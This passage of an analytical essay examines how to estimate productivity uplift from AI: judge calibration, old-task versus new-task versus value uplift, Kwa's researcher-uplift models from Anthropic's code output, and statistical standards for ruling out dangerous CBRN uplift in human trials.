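That calculation assumes the same k for every task, but Claude's errors in Anthropic's test depended on a task's length. People are also least willing to do the longest tasks without AI. Suppose that, of the 16 hours the judge estimated for the researcher's coding, 10 came from tasks short enough to test, with a k of 1.6, and 6 came from longer tasks, with a k anywhere from 0.8 to 3. The true unaided coding time is then between 8.3 and 13.8 hours, and the day's speedup is between 1.5x and 2.2x, not counting sampling error.

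The estimate also depends on who does the timed work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that its human times are probably longer than an expert would need for similar work in their usual job, because the people it timed had much less context. Calibrating a judge with such times would make k look too small and the speedup too large.

Benchmark tests suggest that calibration can work. *BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026) compared time estimates by Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 with recorded human times on cybersecurity contest problems. The models ranked the problems roughly correctly but consistently guessed too high. Part of the gap may arise because the recorded times come from the first person or team to solve each problem, who were probably faster than a typical expert.

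Liu and colleagues then tried a different method. They estimated each problem's difficulty from which AI models could solve it, then converted difficulty into minutes using other tasks on which people had been timed. The estimate was within a factor of two of the recorded time for 92.3% of the contest problems. The sample included only problems that at least one model had solved, so the method's accuracy on harder work is unknown.

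Workers' guesses can be checked in a similar way. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) had beginners answer biology questions with or without language models and track their work with a timer. In such a trial, researchers could ask people in the AI group how long they would have taken without AI. Comparing their average guess with the control group's average time would give a k for self-reports, provided the two groups had comparable people and tasks.

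As of late 2026, nobody appears to have published a calibration of a transcript judge against a randomised trial. METR listed one as possible follow-up work in February, but neither METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, nor METR's *Notes*, which run to mid-November, includes one. The closest substitute is Anthropic's comparison of time estimates with recorded times for software tasks, but those estimates were based on task descriptions, not transcripts.

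METR could start estimating k without recruiting anyone. Its first developer trial recorded times for 110 tasks done without AI, and a judge like Epoch's could read the finished code and guess how long each task took. If the judge were typically off by a factor of 2, comparing its guesses with the recorded times would give k to within about 14%, or somewhat less precisely after allowing for there being only 16 developers. Tasks in that trial averaged about two hours, so k for a two-day task would still be a guess.

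## What if AI changes which tasks people do?

Even if a judge estimated every unaided time correctly, the resulting speedup could overstate the value of AI. The researcher in METR's example spent eight hours on work that would have taken 20 hours by hand, a speedup of 2.5x. But without AI, they would not have attempted 16 hours of coding and would have spent the day differently. To measure how much more the researcher achieves with AI, we would need to compare the day they choose with it to the day they would choose without it.

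### Old tasks, new tasks and value

In May 2026, METR distinguished three measures. "Old tasks" are what a person would do in a typical day without AI, and "new tasks" are what the same person does when they know AI is available, whether or not they use it for a given task.

- Uplift on old tasks is the time the old tasks take without AI, divided by the time they take with it.
- Uplift on new tasks is the same ratio for the new tasks.
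- Uplift in value is the value of a day's work with AI divided by the value of a day's work without it, when the person chooses the tasks each time.

Under some simplifying assumptions,

uplift on old tasks ≤ uplift in value ≤ uplift on new tasks.

In METR's example, an engineer spends an eight-hour day writing four documents and four pull requests, each of which takes an hour by hand. AI then halves the time for a pull request but doesn't speed up documents. If the engineer still gives half the day to each, they now produce four documents and eight pull requests.

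With AI, the old day's work takes 6 hours instead of 8, an uplift of 33%. Without AI, the new day's work would take 12 hours instead of 8, an uplift of 50%. The uplift in value has to lie between them, because of what the engineer could have done and didn't:

1. With AI, the engineer had time for a third more of the old work, or 5⅓ documents and 5⅓ pull requests. The engineer preferred four documents and eight pull requests, so the new day is worth at least a third more than the old one.
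2. Without AI, the engineer had time for two thirds of the new work, or 2⅔ documents and 5⅓ pull requests. The engineer preferred four of each, so the old day is worth at least two thirds of the new one. Value therefore rose by at most 50%.

Economists call this kind of argument revealed preference. Both steps assume that doing a third more of everything makes a day worth a third more. Cunningham and Whitfill (2026) drop that assumption in *Formal Uplift*. They measure value by how many times longer a given result would take without AI than with it. The lower bound then holds for a result as good as the old day's, and the upper bound for one as good as the new day's. If value grows in proportion to output, the two ratios are equal and both bounds apply.

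Where the value falls within the range depends on how well pull requests can substitute for documents. If a day's value is the square root of documents times pull requests, it rises 41%, from 4 to 5.66.

The range widens quickly as AI's effect grows. Suppose a pull request takes five hours by hand and one hour with AI, and value follows the same formula. The engineer goes from four documents and 0.8 of a pull request a day to four of each. Uplift is 67% on old tasks, 124% in value and 200% on new tasks. If coding also took up half the day before AI for the researcher with the 20-hour day, the old day's work would take five hours with AI, so the uplift in value would be between 1.6x and 2.5x.

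The economist A. A. Konüs derived this inequality in 1924 for the cost of living, using prices where METR uses hours. A price index based on the old shopping basket (the Laspeyres index) doesn't account for people switching to whatever has become cheaper. One based on the new basket (the Paasche index) applies the old prices to purchases nobody would have made at those prices. The true change in the cost of living lies between the two.

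Answers to METR's May 2026 survey fit this pattern. Technical workers reported a bigger change in their speed than in the value of their work, as one would expect if they judged speed on their current tasks. They answered the same value question for three dates, giving 1.3x for March 2025, 2x for March 2026 and a forecast of 2.5x for March 2027. METR's staff gave the lowest answers of any group, perhaps because they had the first developer trial in mind.

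### When the order fails

The inequality's upper bound assumes that people used their time well before AI, while its lower bound assumes that they use it well now, which requires knowing where AI helps.

Suppose the engineer in the first example wrongly believes that AI speeds up documents but not pull requests, and switches to seven documents and two pull requests a day. That work would take nine hours by hand, so uplift on new tasks is only 13%, below the 33% on old tasks. The day's value falls by 6% under the square-root formula. The upper bound still holds, but the lower bound and the overall order don't.

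Developers in METR's first trial misjudged AI's average effect, so mistakes like this are plausible. METR gives other reasons why the order could fail. People may spend time on an AI tool now because they expect to be faster later, their employer may reward the wrong things, and there is no single correct way to divide a day into tasks.

Even when people choose their tasks well, uplift on new tasks can far exceed uplift in value. METR calls work that people do only because AI has made it quick "Cadillac tasks". One of the two economists who wrote *Formal Uplift* began building personal apps once Claude Opus 4.5 could produce a working one in a single attempt. Suppose an app takes 40 hours to build by hand and one hour with AI, and AI doesn't help with the other seven hours of the day's work. Uplift on new tasks is 47/8, or 5.9x. But if the app is worth as much as an hour and a half of ordinary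 work, the value of the day's work rises by only 6%. Cunningham and Whitfill suspect that such tasks are common and partly explain why workers report being 2 to 10 times as productive while economic growth remains modest.

Some of this work is useful. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes more than 800 fixes that Claude made in April 2026, which cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to make them. But nobody had been willing to spend that long on them, which suggests the fixes were worth less to the company than four years of an engineer's time.

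### From chat data to the whole economy

The same problem affects estimates for entire economies. Tamkin and McCrory, whose estimates of time saved came from Claude's reading of conversations, extended them to the US economy in three steps:

1. They matched conversations to O*NET, a US catalogue of occupations and their tasks. People regularly used Claude for tasks that account for about 11% of wages.
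2. In those conversations, Claude cut the time by about 80%, a speedup of 5x.
3. They applied Hulten's theorem, an approximation from macroeconomics that multiplies the logarithm of each speedup by the task's original share of costs.

With these rounded inputs, the gain is 0.11 × ln 5 ≈ 0.177, close to the reported figure of roughly 17%. The theorem allows for some switching towards tasks that become cheaper. If people kept exactly the same mix of tasks, the gain would be 1/(0.89 + 0.11/5) − 1, or about 10%.

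METR thinks 17% is probably too high. O*NET tasks are broad groups, such as preparing "invoices, reports, memos, letters, financial statements, and other documents". A 5x speedup on the requests people bring to Claude doesn't mean Claude speeds up everything in the group by 5x.

Suppose an office worker used to spend an hour a day on this group, with six minutes spent turning finished notes into memos and 54 minutes on documents that required phone calls and checking. Claude makes the memos five times as fast and doesn't help with the rest. The worker now writes many more memos, which fill half of the hour. An analyst still sees an hour spent on the group, and an 80% saving in every conversation. But the work that used to fill the hour would still take 55 minutes with Claude, so uplift on the old tasks is 1.09x. Uplift on the new tasks is 3x, because they would take three hours without Claude.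 If every group in the 11% were like this one, the formula would give an economy-wide gain of between 1% and 12%.

METR adds that if people switch tasks enough within a group, an arbitrarily high speedup in the conversations is consistent with an arbitrarily small gain in value. Appel and colleagues later varied how easily people can switch between groups, but they still gave every task within a group the same speedup. The calculation lacks data on how people divided their time within each group before AI, which a survey of workers could supply, at least roughly.

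The 11% describes the old mix of tasks, which creates an error in the other direction and would normally make the estimate a lower bound. METR judges the problem within groups to be larger. That concern is also better supported, because people choose what to ask Claude and have little reason to ask for things it does badly.

### Eight times as much code

Anthropic reports an unusually large change in output: its engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as before coding agents. It also reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures lines of code and not their quality.

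In July 2026, Kwa estimated how much this raised the total output of a researcher. Let β be the share of time that researchers spent on coding before AI. Kwa began with the standard Cobb-Douglas formula, in which

research output = code^β × other work^(1 − β).

If the amount of other work stays the same and code rises by a factor of 8, output rises by 8^β. Kwa set β to 0.5, roughly the median of the values that people he asked found reasonable, which gives a researcher uplift of 8^0.5, or 2.83x. This is an uplift in value, meaning that coding agents are as useful to Anthropic as having its researchers do everything 2.83 times as fast.

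The formula makes an assumption about how well code can replace other research work, such as thinking, writing and talking to colleagues. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If the time needed for a unit of code falls by 1% relative to other work, people produce about σ% more code relative to other work. When σ is below 1, the two are complements, and people shift some of the time they save on code to other work. When σ is above 1, they are substitutes, and people spend more of their day coding. Cobb-Douglas is the case where σ equals 1 and the division of time doesn't change.

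Nobody knows σ for AI research, so Kwa varied it. With g for the speedup per hour of coding and U for researcher uplift, the more general model has two equations:

U = [β × g^(σ − 1) + 1 − β]^(1/(σ − 1)) and 8 = g^σ / U^(σ − 1).

The first gives the uplift, and the second keeps the total increase in code at 8x. With β at a half, Kwa's solutions include these:

| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Speedup per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
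|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114x | 3.5% | 2.56x |
| 0.5 | 23.3x | 17% | 2.75x |
| 1 | 8x | 50% | 2.83x |
| 2 | 4.8x | 83% | 2.91x |
| 3 | 4.2x | 95% | 3.07x |

The elasticity hardly matters between 0.5 and 2, because two effects offset each other. If code and other work are complements, researchers spend less time coding, so only an enormous speedup per hour could have produced eight times as much code. That speedup frees a lot of time for other work. If code and other work are substitutes, researchers have moved most of their day to coding, so a much smaller speedup could have produced the same increase, but each additional line is worth more. An elasticity of zero is impossible in this model, because code would then grow only in proportion to other work. Researchers could at most double their other work even if coding took no time, so code could not have increased eightfold.

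The estimate is stable because total output is known. If Anthropic had instead reported that coding was 8x faster per hour, the same model would give estimates ranging from 2.2x at an elasticity of 0.5 to 4.5x at an elasticity of 2.

The stability of the uplift estimate also depends on code output having risen 8x. Kwa shows that the first-order effect of the elasticity σ disappears when code output rises by a factor of e², or about 7.4. If output had risen only 4x, researcher uplift would be 2.14x at an elasticity of 0.5 and 1.87x at 2, so the elasticity would determine whether uplift was above or below 2x.

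### What would bring the estimate below 2x?

Kwa held fixed coding's share of time and the value of a line of code, both of which matter more than the elasticity. If researchers spent less than a third of their time coding before AI, their uplift would be below 2x even if every new line were as good as an old one, because 8^β is above 2 only when β, coding's share of time, is above one third.

Now suppose that it takes v new lines to do the work of one old line. Real code output has risen by 8/v, and researcher uplift is (8/v)^β. Setting this equal to 2 and solving for v gives the breakdown frontier:

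v = 8 / 2^(1/β).

| Coding's share of time before AI (β) | Uplift if new lines are as good as old ones | v at which uplift falls to 2x | v at which it falls to 1.5x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.68x | 0.5 | 1.6 |
| 33% | 2x | 1 | 2.4 |
| 40% | 2.30x | 1.4 | 2.9 |
| 50% | 2.83x | 2 | 3.6 |
| 60% | 3.48x | 2.5 | 4.1 |

At a half share, the claim that researcher uplift exceeds 2x fails if AI-written code is more than twice as verbose. The best evidence on verbosity comes from METR's first developer trial. Among the ten developers who did tasks both with and without AI, Kwa reports that code changes were between 1.22 and 2.57 times as long when AI was allowed (95% interval). The ends of that interval give researcher uplifts of 2.56x and 1.76x at the same share. The trial used early-2025 models, so the figures may not apply to Anthropic in 2026.

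Kwa argues against very high verbosity. Code per person was already 2.5 times the old level in late 2025, when AI probably wrote most of it, and later models don't seem much wordier, so most of the rise from 2.5x to 8x should be real. This limits v to at most 2.5, if people were producing at least as much real code in late 2025 as before AI and verbosity hasn't grown since. But when v is 2.5, uplift with a half share is 1.79x, so the argument doesn't rule out uplift below 2x.

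Besides verbosity, v also rises when people use AI to generate code they would never have written by hand. Staff at METR now do this, for example to diagram the dependencies in a project or completely redo its statistics for a single sanity check. Kwa derives a lower bound on the value of such code. Most people get a speedup of less than 25x on it and still choose it over an hour of writing core code by hand, so it should be worth at least 4% as much as core code that takes equally long to write by hand. This bound is weak. If half of the new code were worth 10% as much as ordinary code, v would be about 1.8 before any allowance for verbosity.

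Kwa's colleague Nate Rush thinks these problems could add up. If AI code is 1.5 times as verbose and about half of it has very little value, real output has risen about 2.5x, and researcher uplift at a half share is 1.6x. Rush agrees that 2x is plausible, but objects to concluding so much from a single metric.

AI may also speed up low-stakes code more than high-stakes code. Kwa modelled this by assuming that the speedup on high-stakes code is the cube root of the speedup on low-stakes code. Uplift then ranges from 2.33x to 2.66x, depending on how much of researchers' coding time went to low-stakes work. If verbosity is 1.83, his central figure from the trial, the range is 1.84x to 2.08x.

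All of these models assume that researchers divide their time sensibly. Suppose σ is 1, but researchers enjoy working with agents so much that coding grows from 50% to 80% of their day. With a 5x speedup per hour, code output would rise 8x, while other work would fall to 40% of its old level. Research output would rise by (8 × 0.4)^0.5, or 1.79x. The same data would also fit a σ of 1.86 and an uplift of 2.9x if researchers were dividing their time sensibly. Kwa suggests that Anthropic measure how its researchers divide their time to estimate σ, but that would work only if the researchers divide it sensibly.

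Other considerations push the estimate up. Kwa assumed that AI speeds up only coding. If it also makes other work 1.3 times as productive, uplift at a coding share of one half rises from 2.83x to 3.22x, and code would have to be 2.6 times as verbose, rather than 2 times, to bring uplift down to 2x. Code output was also still growing, and by Kwa's extrapolation it had passed 10x by the end of June.

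Anthropic's own staff gave higher figures. In a March 2026 poll of 130 people on its research teams, the median respondent reported producing about 4x as much with the model Mythos Preview as without AI. Anthropic asked about projects they would have worked on anyway, so the answers should be less inflated by Cadillac tasks than most. The company still expects the true figure to be somewhat lower.

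Kwa concludes that coding agents alone probably give researchers more than 2x uplift, with a central estimate of about 2.5x. The direction seems right, but the 2x threshold is less secure than the narrow range from 2.75x to 2.91x suggests. If coding's share was between 40% and 60% and v is between 1 and 2.5, Kwa's simple formula gives an uplift anywhere from 1.6x to 3.5x. Anthropic could narrow that range by having people or models rewrite a random sample of its old and new code as briefly as possible, then comparing how much the old and new code shrink.

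### Researcher uplift and the pace of progress

Anthropic's official assessments sound much less dramatic. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5, the testing report released with the model in June 2026, Anthropic describes the acceleration from AI as "well short of a sustained, AI-attributable doubling" of its overall pace of progress. It adds that AI has accelerated engineering more than research judgment.

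This is compatible with a researcher uplift of 2.83x, because the two figures measure different things. Progress in AI also depends on computing power, so a researcher who writes experiments three times as fast still has to wait for the chips to run them.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, an April 2026 post from an AI safety organisation, contains a rough conversion:

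speed of AI research = researcher uplift^0.55 × increase in computing power^0.45.

With computing power held constant, a researcher uplift of 2.83x becomes 2.83^0.55, or 1.77x. Redwood Research also attributes about a third of AI progress to larger training runs, which faster researchers don't affect, so overall progress would be about 1.5 times as fast. The exponent is a guess. Redwood Research considers values from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible, which would make overall progress between 1.2 and 1.7 times as fast. At an exponent of 0.55, researcher uplift would have to be about 5.3x to double the speed of overall progress.

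Anthropic expects an even weaker link between uplift and progress. In the April 2026 system card for Mythos Preview, it estimated that doubling the pace of progress would take an uplift of roughly 40x, ten times the 4x its staff reported. Redwood Research argues that a 40x uplift would much more than double the pace. This matters for safety because Anthropic treats a doubling as a sign that AI has begun to speed up its own development dangerously. If Anthropic underestimates what researchers can do with fixed computing power, it is closer to that threshold than it believes.

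Redwood Research's own low-confidence estimate of researcher uplift in April was only about 1.55x. For Kwa's formula to produce that figure from 8x the code and a half share, one old line of code would have to be worth more than three new ones.

In the system card for Mythos 5.1, published in September 2026, Anthropic still saw no sustained doubling due to AI, but it was less confident in this assessment than in earlier ones. It reported early signs of possible acceleration and warned that its indicators lag behind events. In the same document, METR suspected that the 4x answers for Mythos Preview had been too high, but expected Mythos 5.1 to provide more uplift than Mythos Preview did. METR did not try to quantify this uplift.

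Two METR reports followed in November. METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above the earlier Fable 5.1 on tasks whose results are easy to verify, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. Anthropic gave METR much more internal information for the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations remained significantly uncertain about how to combine it.

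## Can a study rule out a dangerous level of uplift?

A company deciding how tightly to guard a model needs to know how large the uplift could be, so the upper end of the range matters more than the best estimate. Anthropic applied stricter safeguards when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because it could no longer clearly rule out that the model could significantly help people with basic technical training to obtain weapons of mass destruction. It had not established that the model could do so, and it called the decision a "precautionary and provisional action" (quoted in Ho and Berg, 2025, *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*).

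### Testing for no effect and testing for too much

Most trials test whether AI has no effect. A non-significant result means the data are compatible with no effect, but they may also be compatible with a large one. Suppose 10 people try a task with AI and 10 without, and one person in each group succeeds. The ratio of the success rates is 1, but the 95% interval runs from about 0.07 to 14.

Trials of dangerous capability used to be small. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), Anthropic was the only one of seven AI companies that had reported a human uplift trial by July 2025, and its trial had 8 to 10 people in each group. Graders scored the participants' plans on a detailed rubric, which provides more information about each person than a pass-or-fail grade would.

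A safety claim needs the reverse test. The analyst starts by assuming that uplift is at or above some dangerous level δ and drops that assumption only if

estimated ratio × exp(1.645 × standard error of the log ratio) < δ.

A model whose uplift is exactly δ then has a 5% chance of passing. In Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial, people with LLMs completed the core sequence 0.79 times as often as people without them, and the left-hand side is about 2.15. So the data, which show "no significant difference", rule out a fivefold uplift but not a doubling.

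In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) argue that overlooking a dangerous model is worse than raising a false alarm. They want trials to have at least a 95% chance of detecting the smallest uplift that would be a safety concern. They also want equivalence tests, which check whether an effect lies within stated limits, to replace claims of "no significant difference". Meeting these standards takes more people than most trials have had. If AI made no difference and 6.6% of each group succeeded, a trial would need about 120 people per group for a 95% chance of ruling out a fivefold uplift, and about 640 per group to rule out a doubling.

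### Which threshold?

Most of the thresholds in Anthropic's system cards apply to a model's score on a particular test. For Claude Opus 4, Anthropic asked whether the model matched the experts' average of 22.1% on a set of virology questions, and whether it equalled or beat experts on at least 27 of 33 knowledge questions. For Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic also used two broader levels, CB-1 for known chemical and biological weapons and CB-2 for novel ones. Anthropic's 2x threshold for faster AI progress is closer to an uplift ratio, but it applies to AI research.

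Vaccaro and colleagues define uplift as performance with AI divided by performance without it. They give 5x as an example of the smallest uplift of concern, and we use it here as an illustrative threshold.

An uplift ratio is hard to interpret without the success rate it starts from. In Hong and colleagues' cell-culture task, 55% of people succeeded without LLMs, so even a perfect assistant could have multiplied the rate by only 1.8. A trial on that task would rule out a fivefold increase however capable the model was. If nobody succeeds without AI but some succeed with it, the ratio is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a warning that AI has given people a new capability. A small trial can also produce an infinite ratio by chance. If ten people try without AI and all fail, their true success rate could still be as high as 26%. A threshold should therefore include an absolute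 success rate as well as a ratio.

### What could turn 2.62 into 5?

The usual two-sided 95% interval for the core sequence has an upper limit of 2.62. It describes paid beginners who used mid-2025 models in one laboratory. Let F be the factor by which uplift in the situation of real concern exceeds uplift in the trial. The conclusion that uplift is below 5x survives as long as

F < 5 / 2.62 ≈ 1.9.

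At least five unobserved quantities affect F:

- how much of the model's ability the participants failed to draw out;
- how volunteers differ from people who intend harm;
- what those people could do without the model;
- how accurately graders recognise success;
- how much better later models are.

If each of these raised uplift by 14%, together they would reach the breakdown point. The limit of 2.62 also depends on counting dropouts as failures. Under the worst-case assumption about dropouts, the ratio could be 3.4 before allowing for sampling error, and the upper limit would already be above 5.

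### Ability that participants left unused

The best evidence on the first of these comes from a trial by Zhang and colleagues that gave beginners biology questions. Ten people without science backgrounds answered written questions, alternating between tasks with LLMs and tasks without. Another 47 people, who had science or engineering backgrounds, did longer coding tasks, usually one each, under a single condition. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest task. People in the control condition could search the web but had to avoid AI, including AI summaries in search results.

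Zhang and colleagues describe beginners with LLMs as 4.16 times as accurate as those without, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. These are odds ratios. Accuracy itself rose from about 5% to over 17%, or roughly three and a half times. With OR for the odds ratio and p for the success rate without AI, the conversion is

ratio of success rates = OR / (1 − p + p × OR).

If p is 5%, the interval becomes 2.4x to 5.3x. So the study found clear uplift on questions, but it can't rule out 5x even if F is 1.

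Models working alone often did better than the people using them. On a test of molecular biology methods, models scored 0.492 and assisted beginners 0.253. On LAB-Bench, a test of practical research skills, the scores were 0.605 and 0.422. By copying the model's answers, participants could have multiplied their scores by 1.9 on the first test and 1.4 on the second. These figures are lower bounds on unused ability, because a person using a model well might outscore both the model alone and the person alone. But on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, assisted beginners outscored the best model alone, 0.278 to 0.211.

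Newer models could raise beginners' scores more than the models used in 2025 did. On the Virology Capabilities Test that year, beginners scored 0.051 without LLMs and 0.277 with them. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1, working alone, scored 0.58 on an updated version of the test. If the two versions are comparable, a beginner who copied its answers would score 2.1 times as high as the assisted beginners did.

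| Allowance applied to the laboratory trial | Factor | Upper limit on uplift |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2.6x |
| Unused ability, as on LAB-Bench | 1.4 | 3.8x |
| Unused ability, as on the molecular biology test | 1.9 | 5.1x |
| Unused ability and a newer model, as on the virology test | 2.1 | 5.5x |

The last two rows exceed 5x before the analyst has considered attackers, baselines or graders. But answering questions is very different from working in a laboratory. Nobody can complete a laboratory task by copying a model's answer, and models from the same period that raised accuracy on questions by a factor of about 3.5 had an estimated effect of only 1.42x on a typical laboratory task. The table shows how little unused ability would overturn the conclusion, but it does not estimate how much unused ability there was in the laboratory.

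### Volunteers, baselines and graders

People who intend harm may be more persistent than volunteers, and it is easy to misjudge which way this changes the ratio. Suppose each attempt succeeds 1% of the time without AI and 3% of the time with it, and people may give up after each failure.

| Chance of giving up after a failure | Eventual success without AI | Eventual success with AI | Ratio | Gain (points) |
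|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1% | 3% | 3.0x | 2 |
| 10% | 9% | 24% | 2.6x | 14 |
| 1% | 50% | 76% | 1.5x | 25 |

In this example, persistence halves the ratio but makes the absolute gain twelve times as large. An analyst who looks only at the ratio would conclude that AI matters less to determined people, even though it adds far more successes among them.

The pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, reported in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, shows a similar pattern. Ten employees without laboratory experience tried a harmless three-day procedure, five of them with ChatGPT o1. On the first attempt, three people with AI and one without it finished. After a second attempt, the totals were four and three. A final chemical test confirmed the result for three people with AI and two without. The ratio of successes with AI to successes without it is therefore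 3, 1.3 or 1.5, depending on the outcome, and the 95% interval for the first ratio is very roughly 0.5 to 20.

In that pilot, experts helped participants in both groups who got stuck. An attacker working alone would have no such help, so the control group may have done better than a realistic baseline, which could hide uplift. In Zhang and colleagues' study, everyone doing one long task received the main published source in advance, and people with LLMs scored 0.534, compared with 0.582 for those without. Zhang and colleagues think that handing out the source removed much of what LLMs could have added. The baseline can also be too low if an attacker could already use an older model, since the new model then adds only its improvement over the older one.

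Graders' mistakes can hide a large uplift when success is rare. Suppose 2% of people truly succeed without AI and 10% with it. If graders wrongly pass 5% of the failures, they will record success rates of 6.9% and 14.5%, and a 5x uplift will look like 2.1x. Missing some real successes distorts the ratio less, and doesn't change it at all if graders miss an equal share in both groups.

The Los Alamos team concludes that formal hypothesis tests make little sense for such studies. It argues that people and settings vary too much, and that researchers learn more by recording which mistakes people make at each stage. Its own observations give this some support, since participants found o1's answers so detailed that reading them slowed the work, which a pass rate would not reveal. But a developer still has to decide whether to release a model, and a list of mistakes puts no upper limit on uplift.

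The team's rule of thumb for sample size is one divided by the chance that an attacker would give up after a failure. If that chance is 1%, the study needs about 100 people with AI, which the team considers enough to catch successes that happen about 1% of the time. But at a 1% success rate, 100 people give only a 63% chance of seeing even one success. A 95% chance takes 299 people.

### Amazon's rule for declaring uplift

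A much larger study shows how a carefully designed rule can still treat an uncertain result as a safe one. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights had 527 non-experts write hypothetical plans in the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear domains. At least two technical and two operational specialists scored each plan without knowing whether its author had used the model, and another specialist stepped in when scores differed widely.

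One group planned without the model and then revised its plans with it, a second never used it, and a third used it from the start. This design estimates both generative uplift, the model's effect on plans written from scratch, and revisionist uplift, its effect on existing plans. Gupta and colleagues call uplift "material" if, on at least one metric, both effects are statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons and both are at least 10% of the metric's range.

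Only the radiological domain met this standard. Amazon then added safety training and updated its filters, and a retest no longer found material uplift. Setting the thresholds in advance and repeating the test after the changes are strengths of the study.

The rule's conditions only protect against false alarms, though, so a study can still miss a real effect. Suppose scores on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 20 points, the correction covers 20 comparisons, and 45 people with the model are compared with 90 without it. A difference then has to reach about 11 points to be significant. If the true effect is 10 points, the difference will be significant only about 39% of the time, and the rule also requires a second significant result. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that such strict corrections can hide real risks.

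Requiring both kinds of uplift is also a problem when the generative and revisionist effects are both significant but in opposite directions, as Gupta and colleagues found in at least one domain. The rule does not count such a result as material uplift, even though an attacker could use the model in whichever way helps.

Amazon could use the same data for the reverse test by checking whether the upper limit on every metric is below 10 points. In the example, a model with no effect would pass on any single metric about 86% of the time, but it would pass on all 20 only about 5% of the time if the metrics were independent. Real metrics overlap, so it would pass more often than that, but a harmless model could still easily fail.

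### Trials with experts

Developers also worry about uplift for people who already have training. Anthropic ran two biology uplift trials for Claude Mythos Preview, and *Section 2*, a secondary summary of the system card, gives figures for the virology trial. Average scores ranged from 0.27 for the control group to 0.68 for Mythos Preview used as an agent, a ratio of 2.5. If the maximum score is 1, no model could have achieved a ratio above 3.7, so this trial could not have reached a 5x threshold. Critical errors are easier to interpret. Participants made an average of 6.6 with the older Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.3 with Mythos Preview, which shows how quickly a result for one model can become out of date.

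For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic relied partly on specialists' ratings of how much the model helped them, on a scale from 0 (nothing beyond a simple web search) to 4 (the insight of a world-leading expert). The median rating in biology was 2. In chemistry, two experts thought the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0. When experts disagree this much, an average of three ratings depends heavily on who the raters are.

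Another exercise paired five biologists with specialists in using LLMs and gave them 16 hours to plan a defence against a hypothetical crop disease. Two teams included specialists in plant disease and three did not. The graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart, and Anthropic concluded that the generalists had largely overcome their lack of expertise. Pairing biologists with skilled users is a good way to leave less of the model's ability unused. But every team had the model, so the exercise cannot measure uplift. The only evidence about how teams would have done without the model is that seven of nine participants thought they could not have completed the task. Five teams are also too few to show that specialists and generalists did equally well.

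Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 had not crossed its CB-2 threshold. It had reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5, but called that "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* points out how much the Mythos 5.1 decision depends on evaluations run by people.

### Bounds for a model that nobody tested

Human trials take months, and by the time one ends, developers have usually released a better model. Zhang, Skalnes and colleagues (2026), in *Bounding the Causal Impact of ML-assisted Decision-Making via Counterfactual Correctness*, show what an old trial can reveal about a new model. Their main example is a system that suggests diagnoses to doctors. Researchers run the new model on the old trial's cases and compare its suggestions with the correct diagnoses, which are known by then. The method makes four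 main assumptions:

1. The outcome has a known minimum and maximum.
2. A correct suggestion never leads to a worse outcome than an incorrect one.
3. People trust more accurate models more. If two models make the same correct suggestion, the more accurate one does at least as much good, and if they make the same mistake, it does at least as much harm.
4. When a model makes a neutral suggestion, such as raising no alert, its accuracy makes no difference. The method also works without this assumption, but the bounds may be wider.

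The researchers calculate an upper bound for each case, then average over all the cases. If the new model makes the same correct suggestion as a more accurate tested model, the outcome can be no better than it was with that model. The tested model's result is also an upper limit if the new model is wrong where the tested model was right. If neither comparison is available, the researchers use the maximum possible outcome. They find the lower bound in a similar way.

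In five simulations based partly on data from the Dane County bail trial, the ranges were 0.12 to 0.45 wide on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.28 to 0.80 for an earlier method. All of them contained the true value.

The upper bound is uninformative when a new model gives a correct, non-neutral answer and is more accurate than every tested model, which is the case where people making safety decisions need an informative bound. Assumption 3 sets no upper limit in this case because no tested model was at least as accurate, and assumption 2 limits the outcome only when the new model is wrong. The method therefore uses the maximum possible outcome as the upper bound.

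Suppose a new model beats all the tested ones and answers 70% of cases correctly. Old results limit success to 10% on the cases it gets wrong, but set no limit on the cases it gets right. The upper bound on overall success is then 0.7 × 100% + 0.3 × 10%, or 73%. If the model answers 90% correctly, the bound rises to 91%, so an old trial can rule out less as new models improve. The lower bound can still be useful, so the method is more likely to show that a new model is dangerous than that it is safe.

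The assumptions also fit chatbots less well than diagnostic systems. A conversation contains many suggestions, and a correct answer can do harm if it is too long for a beginner to follow, as some of o1's answers were at Los Alamos. Zhang, Skalnes and colleagues offer tests that can expose a false assumption. For example, researchers can check whether people did better on average when a tested model was wrong than when another model was right. But the tests compare averages, while the assumptions concern every individual. Even if the assumptions pass the tests on old models, they may not hold for a new one.

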